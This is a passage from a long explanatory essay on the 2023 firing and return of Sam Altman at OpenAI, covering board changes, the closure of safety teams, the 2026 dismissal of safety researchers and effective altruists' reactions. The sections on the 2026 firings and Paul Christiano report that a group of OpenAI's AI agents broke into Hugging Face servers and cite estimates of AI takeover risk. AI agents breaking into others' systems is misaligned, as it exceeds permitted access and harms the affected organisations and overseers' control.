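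The theory also fits badly with how quickly the talks failed. Directors who had fired Altman to arrange a merger would presumably have checked first that Amodei was interested and that the obstacles were manageable. Instead, Anthropic raised practical problems on the first call that Sutskever described, and the idea went no further. Marketing AI Institute guesses that the problems involved both companies' agreements with their investors. That is plausible, and a prepared board would have looked into those agreements. No message or testimony made public so far shows that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic before they fired Altman.

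### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner also made her remark about OpenAI's collapse that weekend. Sutskever remembered it from a meeting between the directors and the executive team. The executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

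Toner has described the remark as her answer to the OpenAI lawyer who warned her about her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organization). In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she said the lawyer had tried to argue that the law required the directors to step down immediately. According to The Decoder, she meant the remark as a response to this pressure.

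The lawyer may have been at the meeting with the executives, or Toner may have made the same point twice. The difference matters somewhat, because in reply to a legal threat she was correcting a mistake about what the law required of her, but in reply to executives who were afraid for their company, she sounds as though she didn't much care whether it survived.

Toner was largely right about the law. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, told the jury in 2026 that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that nonprofits have no owners, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI's directors therefore had no general duty to protect the value of investors' shares. If they could have kept the company alive only by abandoning the mission, their duty would have been to the mission. The lawyer's argument, as Toner reports it, would make sense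 for an ordinary company but not for one controlled by a nonprofit.

But the directors had a duty of care as well as a duty to the mission. The for-profit company was by far the most valuable thing the nonprofit controlled, and directors who wrecked it carelessly could be failing the charity as well as the investors. They would need some reason to think that the collapse would help humanity, or at least that saving the company would do more harm. That was hard to argue in November 2023. By Monday, Microsoft was offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so a collapse would probably have moved the same people and much of the same technology to a company with no charitable board above it.

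This may be why Sutskever disagreed with her at the time. Toner doesn't seem to have wanted a collapse either. She said on the podcast in 2024 that many people hadn't wanted the company to fall apart, "us included". Critics accused her of contradicting herself, but Marcus pointed out that what the board preferred was separate from what the mission allowed. A hospital trustee can say that closing the hospital might fit its charitable purpose while working hard to keep it open.

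Toner's remark is weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic. It doesn't mention Anthropic, and Microsoft was better placed than anyone to gain if OpenAI collapsed. The remark shows that she put the mission above the company, which was her job, and that she could be tactless about it.

### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic's founders

In the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever about personal connections between Toner and Anthropic. She asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Holden Karnofsky was associated with it too, and whether he was married to Daniela Amodei. She then established that Daniela and Dario Amodei were siblings and that both were at Anthropic. When she asked whether Karnofsky was also associated with Anthropic, Sutskever said he believed so, "at least at some point". Her next questions were about Toner's paper.

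Sutskever's lawyer objected that this was irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy didn't say what the connections were supposed to prove, but the implication is clear enough. OpenAI was defending Altman's credibility, and it would help that defense if the people who called him a liar seemed to favor a competitor.

These connections are real, but they are weak evidence that the directors favoured Anthropic. Toner had left Open Philanthropy by the start of 2019, and Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021. She doesn't share Karnofsky's marriage and family ties to the Amodeis. The same reasoning would also implicate OpenAI, which took Open Philanthropy's money, gave Karnofsky a board seat and employed both Amodeis.

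The strongest form of the argument is shorter than Eddy's. Karnofsky had a conflict of interest, and when he invited Toner, a friendly acquaintance, to take his place on the board, he may well have hoped for a successor who shared his outlook. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also sat on Anthropic's board for a time, which was a more direct link between the foundation and Anthropic than a marriage. Toner therefore probably knew people close to Anthropic and could easily reach its leaders. But these facts don't show that any of those people asked her to do anything, or that she stood to gain if Anthropic did well. No public evidence shows that she held a financial stake in Anthropic or was promised a job there.

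Willison quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist, evidently Dario Amodei, had once gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they left to form Anthropic after they failed. The Times gave the date as 2021, though The Information says the Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020.

This could have been a motive for revenge two years later, but the earlier attempt suggests that effective altruist or family ties to Anthropic's founders were far from enough to turn a director against Altman. McCauley was already a director at the time, and Karnofsky probably was too, so one would expect such ties to have had their effect then, yet Altman kept his job. This isn't decisive, because the earlier board may have had too many of his friends on it for two directors to make a difference.

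By the autumn of 2023 some of OpenAI's executives were worried about effective altruism, but their concern seems to have been mostly about publicity. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had a Slack discussion two days before the firing about their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning that it should distance itself further from the movement. The report contains no sign that they suspected Toner of working for Anthropic.

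Altman had also complained to D'Angelo about Anthropic. In her deposition, excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner described an email that Altman sent the board in April 2023. Altman wrote that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, which let people use chatbots from several AI developers. Toner later learned that the only objection Altman had raised with D'Angelo himself was that Poe used Anthropic's models.

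According to Toner, the directors had already agreed that close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI would disqualify someone. Quora only used other companies' models, so she thought D'Angelo was well within the rule. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them. This is her account, and Altman might have had a real concern about a director who was also a competitor's customer. But by the standard she described, her own connections to Anthropic, through a former employer and a previous holder of her seat, would not have disqualified her either.

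The reasons the directors gave under oath don't involve Anthropic. In the excerpts that Heath published, McCauley confirmed that six incidents contributed to the firing: the misrepresentation about Toner, Altman's slowness to add an AI safety expert to the board, ChatGPT's launch, and the disputes over the GPT-4 enhancements, the test in India and GPT-4 Turbo. A lawyer proposed each one and she agreed, so the list may be incomplete, and a director who favored a competitor would be unlikely to volunteer that. Still, all six are complaints about how Altman dealt with his own board and staff.

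## Whether the new board was a purge of safety-minded directors

Three of the four directors who fired Altman left the board when he returned. Those three, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, were more closely associated with AI safety than D'Angelo, who stayed. To some people this looked like a purge, in which Altman and his investors replaced directors who cared about safety with people who cared about business.

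The change of board was a purge of safety-minded directors only if Altman's side wanted them out because of their concern about safety, and not just because they had fired him. It's easy to show that the new board knew less about AI safety than the old one, but much harder to establish that motive.

### Who left and who came

The deal of 21 November 2023 removed people on both sides of the dispute, since Altman and Brockman lost their seats too. D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers formed a temporary board that was meant to choose a larger one. Fortune (2023), citing The Verge, reported that Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats on the larger board. Altman got one in March 2024. Microsoft got only a non-voting observer, whom it withdrew that July. Brockman has not returned to the board.

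Three other directors joined the board alongside Altman in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. OpenAI said they had experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments". When it appointed Toner in 2021, it had emphasized her knowledge of AI policy and called the appointment a step toward safe and responsible deployment. The board now had seven members, none of whom had a professional background in AI safety.

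| New director | On the board | Background | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | From November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; co-founder of Sierra | None known |
| Lawrence Summers | November 2023 to November 2025 | Economist and former Treasury secretary | None known |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | From March 2024 | Physician; former head of the Gates Foundation | None known |
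| Nicole Seligman | From March 2024 | Lawyer; former Sony executive | None known |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024; gone by May 2026 | Chief executive of Instacart, later an OpenAI executive | None known |
| Paul Nakasone | From June 2024 | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Cybersecurity |
| Zico Kolter | From August 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Research on AI safety and robustness |
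| Adebayo Ogunlesi | From January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | None known |
| David Vélez | From July 2026 | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | None known |
| Robin Vince | From July 2026 | Chief executive of the bank BNY | None known |
| Paul Christiano | From September 2026 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Research on alignment; government testing of AI models |

Kolter was the new board's first AI safety specialist. OpenAI said his work "predominantly focuses on AI safety, alignment, and the robustness of machine learning classifiers", and he has also developed automated ways to test how robust AI models are. McCauley had complained that Altman was slow to add an AI safety expert to the board, but the board that replaced hers wasn't quick either, appointing Kolter almost nine months after the deal.

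Most later appointments continued the emphasis on business. CIO Africa's *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI's Board Of Directors* quotes OpenAI praising his experience in corporate finance and infrastructure investment, which was useful to a company that needed enormous data centers. *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince joined both the nonprofit and for-profit boards. Summers had resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. If nobody else has left since May 2026, the nonprofit's board now has eleven members.

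### The negotiation over seats

Fortune (2023) reported on the Sunday after the firing, citing people close to the talks, that Altman wanted directors removed before he would come back. The directors were already vetting possible successors, and several people expected Taylor to be on the new board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which according to Luciano-Adams included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

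Some of the vetting took place by text message on 21 November, when Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The messages became a trial exhibit, and GeekWire described a version that showed most of the names. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board for 14 years. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

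The candidates Microsoft's executives liked included a former chief operating officer of Airbnb, a former president of Disney's television group and a former marketing chief of Netflix. Smith recommended people as "solid, thoughtful, calm" or "incredibly smart, firm, practical". Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a safety background. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

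These messages are the best evidence for a purge. Altman, whom the board had just fired for a lack of candor, and his largest investor were helping to choose the people who would supervise him, and they do not seem to have looked for safety expertise. But this shows indifference to safety expertise, not hostility toward it. Nadella thought that inexperienced directors had nearly destroyed a company Microsoft depended on, so he would probably have looked for experienced ones whatever he thought about the dangers of AI.

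Microsoft also had less influence than the messages suggest. It proposed 13 or 14 people, according to The American Bazaar, and none of its preferred candidates was on the first board. When a lawyer asked Nadella what recourse Microsoft would have if OpenAI ignored its recommendations, he answered, "None." He also testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions, GeekWire reported. Still, Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024, and neither of the people he objected to has ever been a director.

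Altman didn't get a free choice either. That evening he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman seemed to agree, but said he would accept it. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the others could live with it. It isn't clear whether he was complaining about Summers or the whole deal, but he doesn't sound like he was picking the board he wanted. Presumably the old board, or some of it, had insisted on terms he disliked.

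### Why those three lost their seats

The old directors legally had to approve the change of board. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new one. The old directors also won some concessions, including the outside investigation.

But with nearly all the staff threatening to leave for Microsoft, the directors had little real choice. Altman said on a podcast in 2024, in a clip that Molo played to the jury, that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

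Toner and McCauley lost their seats because of pressure from Altman's side, and the simplest explanation for that pressure is that they had fired him. Anyone who returns to a job after being fired will want different bosses, whether the quarrel was about AI safety, money or personal dislike. The employees' letter also demanded that the whole board resign, including directors who weren't known for worrying about AI.

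D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and kept his seat, which is often cited as evidence against a purge. It is good evidence that Altman didn't get rid of everyone who had challenged him. But D'Angelo wasn't known as a safety-minded director, so a purge of safety-minded directors would have produced the same pattern. He may instead have stayed because he had looked for a compromise that weekend and the new board needed somebody who knew the company. Four directors are too few to separate these explanations.

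Sutskever is the hardest of the three to describe as a victim. He signed the letter demanding that the board, including himself, resign, and he remained an OpenAI employee for another six months. His co-founder Brockman, who had opposed the firing, also permanently lost his board seat.

### The safety teams close

OpenAI's safety work suffered in 2024, as one would expect if the new board cared less about safety. In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on how to control very capable AI systems, resigned. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who had described the Bing test in India, estimated that about half of the staff working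 on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August. In October, Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had led, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

Explaining his departure on X, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, when the new board was in office, and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. But he also wrote that "over the past years", when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were still directors, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, having safety-minded directors had not prevented the problem.

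Nobody has shown that the new directors ordered or approved the closures. Managers usually decide how to organize research teams, and a board might hear about it afterward. The firing may have contributed to the team's closure without anyone having planned that at the time. The team's co-leader had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which can't have helped the team get computing power.

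### A committee that can stop a release

The board created a Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after the team closed. This was a more substantial change than the conflict-of-interest policy and whistleblower hotline it had announced in March alongside a committee on OpenAI's mission and strategy. But Altman was initially a member of the new safety committee, which would have made it hard for the committee to supervise him as chief executive. He was still on it when Kolter joined in August. In September Altman left and Kolter became chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

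The committee got firmer powers through conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI needed both officials not to object to its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. The attorneys general reviewed the plan for about a year, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions in October 2025.

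The conditions require the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The safety and security committee must belong to the nonprofit's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting the release of a model that has met OpenAI's own standards. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

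These powers partly address the old directors' complaint that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews. The nonprofit's committee now has authority over safety practices across all of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes this authority as the final say over releasing new models. The old board could fire the chief executive but had no comparable committee to check a particular model.

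The committee is less independent than its powers suggest. In May 2026, Taylor testified that the nonprofit and the for-profit company had the same directors except for Kolter, Courthouse News reported. Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors therefore also had duties to the company that the nonprofit was supposed to control. They were meant to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but it is hard for one person to keep the two roles separate.

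The committee's powers are also not good evidence that the people who negotiated the 2023 deal cared about safety. OpenAI agreed to the conditions two years later, when it badly needed the attorneys general's consent. The conditions limit what a board of any outlook can do, but they are better evidence of what the attorneys general wanted than of what Taylor, Summers or Altman wanted.

### The firings of 2026

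Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of breaking its rules on confidential information. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said that how the company had talked about their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

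Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how a group of its AI agents had broken into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

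OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not published the investigation, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reasons to protect.

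Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said California law protects employees who report problems to the government or inside their company, not those who take them to private outsiders. If he is right, the board's whistleblower hotline covers reports the law already protects, and doesn't help someone accused of telling an outside safety group too much. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the same week, but Nolan reported that it was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, so it shouldn't be taken as a response to the firings.

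These firings are very weak evidence that the 2023 deal purged safety-minded directors, though critics of the deal can easily read them that way. They happened nearly three years later, when only two of the three directors who took over in November 2023, Taylor and D'Angelo, were still on the board. No public evidence shows that the board took part in the decision. Even directors who worried a great deal about AI might have fired these employees for leaking, if they did leak.

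### Paul Christiano joins the board

Three weeks before the firings, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, who had closer ties to effective altruism than most of the directors it lost in 2023. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a housemate of Karnofsky. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and did early work on training AI models with human feedback. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

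In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but warned that these were rough personal judgments. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and he said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

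By November Christiano was more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that their security was too weak, so an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead if they later slowed down for safety. He thought fixing their security would take at least months. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

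In 2023 Altman tried to remove Toner over a paper that mildly criticized OpenAI. Christiano called for OpenAI and its competitors to stop a central part of their work, and he was still a director when Constantin's article appeared. So OpenAI can now tolerate a much harsher critic than Toner on its board, at least for a couple of months.

Christiano's appointment doesn't prove that the 2023 deal was harmless, and the firings don't prove that it was a purge. OpenAI appointed him after a summer in which its agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and when it had about seven weeks left to find a second nonprofit director who wasn't on the company's board. Altman and his colleagues might have accepted him under those pressures even if they had been glad to be rid of directors like him in 2023. He also has less power than those directors had. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever held three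 of six votes, enough to block any decision that needed a majority. Christiano and Kolter, the two directors who have worked on AI safety, hold two of about eleven.

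## What effective altruists concluded

Effective altruists were arguing about how the firing had hurt them long before Christiano joined OpenAI's board. They did so mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, an older site whose readers worry about AI but don't all belong to the movement. The forum post that reported the firing on 17 November 2023 quoted the board's statement and added that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Members were therefore discussing those ties within hours, days before the movement appeared in headlines.

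The movement had no official response. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the firing. It was in an awkward position because McCauley helped govern Effective Ventures, the charity that housed it.

The post-mortems came from bloggers and forum users. They show which arguments some members took seriously but reveal very little about what most members thought. People who post are a small, self-selected part of the movement, and a comment's score depends on who happened to read it. The people who knew most were also missing. Wei Dai, a forum contributor, complained that the insiders who could best explain what had happened were choosing not to talk or had committed not to.

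### The first five days

Many of the first commenters assumed that the directors had fired Altman over safety, and some approved. One said that if the board thought he was taking the company in an unsafe direction, they were glad it had acted. A critic called this "incredibly short-sighted", because Altman could easily start another AI company or pressure the board to resign. At the time, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave him a 50 percent chance of returning as chief executive.

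The safety theory lost support after Lightcap and then Shear denied it. One member wrote that the news "demolishes my previous theory" and was utterly confusing. Others criticized the directors. One wrote that they had "taken a shot without any ammunition", and another called the episode a second Sam Bankman-Fried situation, in which effective altruists had gained control of billions of dollars and used it irresponsibly.

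The best early defense of the board was that keeping Altman was also a risk. OpenAI's nonprofit board reassured people who might otherwise have distrusted a company building dangerous technology. One commenter argued that if the directors had lost confidence in Altman but left him in charge, he would have kept benefiting from their implied approval. This is a good argument for doing something about Altman, but the board had other ways to withdraw its approval besides firing him without an explanation.

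On 20 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a summary of the known facts, *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. He called the removal "massively botched" whatever its justification, since the directors needed to share their reasons if they had good ones. He didn't accept that it was purely a fight between "doomers" and accelerationists, because Altman had often said that he took the risk of extinction seriously. Mowshowitz also reported that people in the technology industry expected the affair to permanently discredit effective altruism and all concern about AI safety. He wrote that they made that prediction every week, but this time it was far louder and more believable.

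When the two sides agreed on Altman's return, forum users quarreled over how to describe it. The title of the thread now called *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* originally included the news that "EAs are out" of the board. Some readers thought this sounded tribal, as if only effective altruists could be trusted to care about safety. Others replied that it was true and obviously relevant to the forum. The poster removed the phrase after learning that Summers, a new director, liked effective altruism. Another user wrote, "in this fiasco, we at least were the good guys!", arguing that a chief executive shouldn't control the board that supervises him. That user wrote "we" as if Toner and McCauley had acted on the movement's behalf, which many other members denied.

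### Whether the firing was justified

Zvi has argued ever since that the board was right to fire Altman but explained itself badly. In *OpenAI #12*, published on 31 March 2025, he wrote that what Altman reportedly told Sutskever about McCauley was enough to justify firing him. Zvi thought a board should fire a chief executive "pretty much no matter what" if he lies to one director about another to gain control of the board. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI, and McCauley has agreed under oath that Altman misrepresented her.

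But he went too far in concluding that the directors either had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman or were lying about what had happened. WilmerHale thought that Altman's conduct allowed the board to remove him but didn't require it. The directors could also have been sincere but wrong about incidents they hadn't checked.

Zvi offered two explanations for the directors' silence. In 2023 he suggested that they had many small examples of dishonesty but no single damning one, and that people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. This fits how OpenAI's staff reacted to the story about the duplicated assignment. By 2025 he was emphasizing that the directors wanted to protect Murati, though he noted that this couldn't explain why they hadn't told her their reasons.

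Other commenters thought that directors shouldn't have acted without evidence they could publish. One pointed out that the boards of large companies usually warn their partners, explain their decisions plainly and work to win support for them, and that such customs tend to exist for good reasons.

A LessWrong user thought the four directors should have called a meeting of all six, told Altman and Brockman what they intended to do, and listened to their answer before voting. The user guessed that the four hadn't done this because they feared Altman would change one of their minds, and argued that directors that unsure of a decision should ask whether they ought to be making it. The directors could reply, correctly, that a persuasive liar can talk people out of a correct decision, but that reasoning would justify never hearing an accused person's side.

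A programmer on LessWrong listed less drastic steps the board could have taken. With four of the six votes, the directors could have appointed allies to the empty seats, removed Altman or Brockman from the board while leaving Altman in his job, or publicly supported Toner and asked Altman for a plan to improve safety. One reply was that Altman would have treated new directors as a vote of no confidence and might have retaliated. That is possible, but the four would then have had a larger majority and no staff revolt already under way. This is probably the most useful criticism of the board from these discussions, although it assumes that the four could have agreed on whom to appoint.

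### Whether the movement was responsible

Zvi also thought that effective altruism had nothing to do with the directors' decision. He called the claim that it did a "false narrative" spread largely by Altman's allies. In his account, the movement mattered only because Altman feared it. Keach Hagey reported that the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman at a dinner that effective altruists had won over half the company. Zvi thought the warning was false, but he believed that stories like it made Altman suspicious enough to mislead the board and try to remove Toner.

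Later testimony about Sutskever supports Zvi's account of who began the effort to remove Altman. But some effective altruists with no grudge against the directors also guessed at a safety motive that first weekend, so the coup story didn't come only from hostile people.

Alexander's best-known defense of the movement, published on Astral Codex Ten in late November 2023, made it harder to claim that the movement had no part in the affair. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* lists the movement's achievements, including saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. Its achievements in AI include two seats on OpenAI's board and "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". The claim of majority control sounds partly like a joke, but if the board seats count as an achievement, critics can reasonably count what happened on the board as a failure of the movement.

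Alexander partly accepted this. He described the firing and the alliance with Bankman-Fried as "comparatively minor" next to the lives saved, and argued that any group that does a lot will have some scandals. After Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the forum, Eli Lifland replied on 1 December that some of its arguments were weak and that it didn't show the movement had done more good than harm. He pointed out that, judging by surveys, most highly engaged effective altruists think catastrophic and long-term risks matter most, with AI the most common first choice. If they are right, saving people from malaria might not make up for a serious mistake about AI. Alexander later admitted an error, which Lifland said answered some of his criticism.

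A LessWrong commenter held the movement responsible more directly. Open Philanthropy's founders had called themselves effective altruists, and the foundation had obtained a seat on OpenAI's board, so the commenter argued that the conduct of whoever held the seat reflected on the movement. Toner owed her career partly to the movement, which claimed unusually high standards of honesty. If she had used the same deceptive tactics as Altman, the commenter wrote, "she did not honor the EA name".

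The point about the seat is fair, although Open Philanthropy seems to have had no formal claim to it after Karnofsky left. The charge against Toner needs an example of deception. She and the other directors hid their plan from Altman, but that is different from telling one colleague something false about another.

Gwern, whose analysis of the board's votes had circulated during the crisis, thought that critics exaggerated how much power the movement had. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, overseen the design of the structure that let the board fire him, and voted for its directors. He could have covered Open Philanthropy's $30 million himself. In Gwern's view, Altman gave effective altruists their influence with good intentions, then regretted it when OpenAI became far more valuable than anyone had expected. The directors were slow to distrust him because a schemer would probably not have given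 them the power to fire him.

This convincingly explains the directors' patience. But Open Philanthropy had proposed the grant that came with the board seat, so effective altruists had sought influence at OpenAI, not just accepted it.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

The WilmerHale summary changed few minds. When OpenAI announced its new directors in March 2024, a forum user asked what had gone wrong with the movement's involvement in the company. Someone replied that it wasn't clear anything had, since the people involved had managed a difficult situation as well as they could. Another user called the directors' silence "staggering incompetency" and added in a note, "Nothing has really changed my mind here". This user did not believe the firing had been an attempted effective altruist coup, but thought many people now repeated that explanation out of habit.

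A skeptic on LessWrong wrote that the investigation had been a whitewash from the beginning, but that the wording of its summary was hardly flattering to Altman. Both sides could find support in the summary, which may be why it persuaded so few people.

Some effective altruists became more distrustful of OpenAI in 2024. In *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a forum user wrote that Altman was unusually good at seeming genuine, but that his promises had become too inconsistent to take literally. The user advised judging OpenAI only by its actions, which the user said looked like those of an ordinary fast-growing startup.

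A LessWrong commenter was also suspicious of Altman's early motives. Citing emails between Altman and Musk, the commenter suggested that Altman had given the board its power because he expected Musk to run OpenAI and wanted directors who might one day remove Musk. This attributes much worse intentions to Altman than Gwern had. But the commenter wasn't sure that the dates fit, and the theory can't explain Toner's appointment in 2021, three years after Musk left.

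In a May 2024 interview, Toner gave the examples that people on the forum had wanted since the first weekend. They came six months too late to help the board, and none of the better-known writers in these discussions seems to have changed their mind because of them.

Sworn testimony has mostly confirmed what people already believed. After someone posted part of Sutskever's deposition on LessWrong in 2025, one reader found most of it "interesting but unsurprising", but was more surprised that Sutskever didn't know for certain who was paying his lawyers. Zvi (2025) covered the testimony that November and quoted a post arguing that people shouldn't excuse Altman's behavior as typical of a chief executive. There is no sign that the 2026 trial caused any prominent effective altruist to reverse their opinion of the firing.

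The clearest public changes of mind came in the first few days and were about facts. One forum user withdrew a claim that the board had been negotiating with Altman, then another about what Shear knew when he took the job, and then stepped back from the discussion. Alexander's emphasis also shifted. In November he called the firing minor compared with 200,000 lives saved, but two months later he called it the second-biggest disaster the movement had faced. These descriptions are compatible, since the second compared the firing only with the movement's other disasters.

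### The lessons they proposed

Alexander warned against learning too much from the affair. In *Against learning from dramatic events*, published in January 2024, he argued that the lessons of FTX and OpenAI seemed to be opposite. After FTX, critics told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive evidence, to insist on strong boards, and to say nothing in a scandal until a good lawyer approved. After OpenAI, people told them to wait for conclusive evidence, beware of overly strong boards and tell their side of the story immediately. "I'm not denying we screwed up both times," he wrote. But he thought that people who react as strongly as possible to each disaster will make one mistake and then the opposite one.

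A forum reader agreed with the general point but called his version of the critics' arguments "an annoying strawman". The two sets of lessons are less contradictory than they look. Silence is good advice for someone who may face prosecution, as people at FTX did, but OpenAI's directors were making an accusation. A board can also take early signs of dishonesty seriously and investigate them before firing anyone.

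The most common lesson was to prepare a public case. A commenter in March 2024 pointed out that when a chief executive leaves "to spend time with family", both sides have usually agreed to keep quiet, but a board that suddenly fires someone needs to have its reasons ready, at least for the staff. The commenter had talked to a couple of OpenAI employees and believed they didn't know the reasons. If the directors were keeping a dangerous technical secret, they could at least have said that there was one.

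The four directors may have struggled to agree on a public explanation in the middle of a crisis because they barely knew one another, as a LessWrong writer suggested soon after the firing. The writer would have bet at even odds that, apart from Toner and McCauley, no two of them had spent more than ten hours together. Sutskever later testified that he had rarely dealt with either woman, which supports this. The writer expected the directors to publish their reasons once they had time to agree on the wording, but the four never did so together. If they couldn't agree on an explanation afterward, that is a good reason to have written one before the vote.

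Winning the staff's support beforehand would have been even harder. The directors were counting on Murati, so they could at least have given her their reasons and asked whether she would defend them. Consulting many more people would probably have alerted Altman. Employees also stood to make money from the planned share sale, so even a well-documented case might not have persuaded them. A reader of Zvi's first post was more pessimistic, concluding that if a nonprofit AI lab ever slows down, a giant company will offer its staff whatever it takes to hire them away.

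Wei Dai thought that effective altruists should have prepared years earlier. They could have made their support for OpenAI publicly conditional on being free to criticize it. They could also have pressed the company to let employees criticize it, so that outsiders would know why researchers had left to found Anthropic. Or they could have refused to back Altman at all and campaigned for regulation from outside. Altman could have rejected any conditions, especially if Gwern was right that he didn't need the money. Staying outside would have meant giving up the access to OpenAI that Open Philanthropy had valued most.

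Lovely, writing in Obsolete, wanted the movement to put less faith in heroic individuals and more in institutions that can survive misjudging someone. But OpenAI's founders and early leaders had tried to build such an institution, and Lovely acknowledged that it had not withstood a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion.

Some effective altruists worried that the same few people held too many positions. When Altman returned, one forum user pointed out that Toner and McCauley also sat on the boards of important EA organizations, and thought their performance at OpenAI was surely relevant to those roles. In March 2024 another user noted that they were still two of the five members of GovAI's advisory board, but did not spell out the implications. The concern also applied to Anthropic, since Alexander had written that most of the trustees who control it were effective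 altruists.

A rule could keep people with close ties to a major funder or a competitor off an AI company's board. It might have spared Toner the suspicion that she favored Anthropic, but it would also have excluded many of the people who knew most about AI safety in 2021. Sutskever would still have been on the board, waiting for enough votes to remove Altman.

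## What the episode changed in views of safety-minded boards

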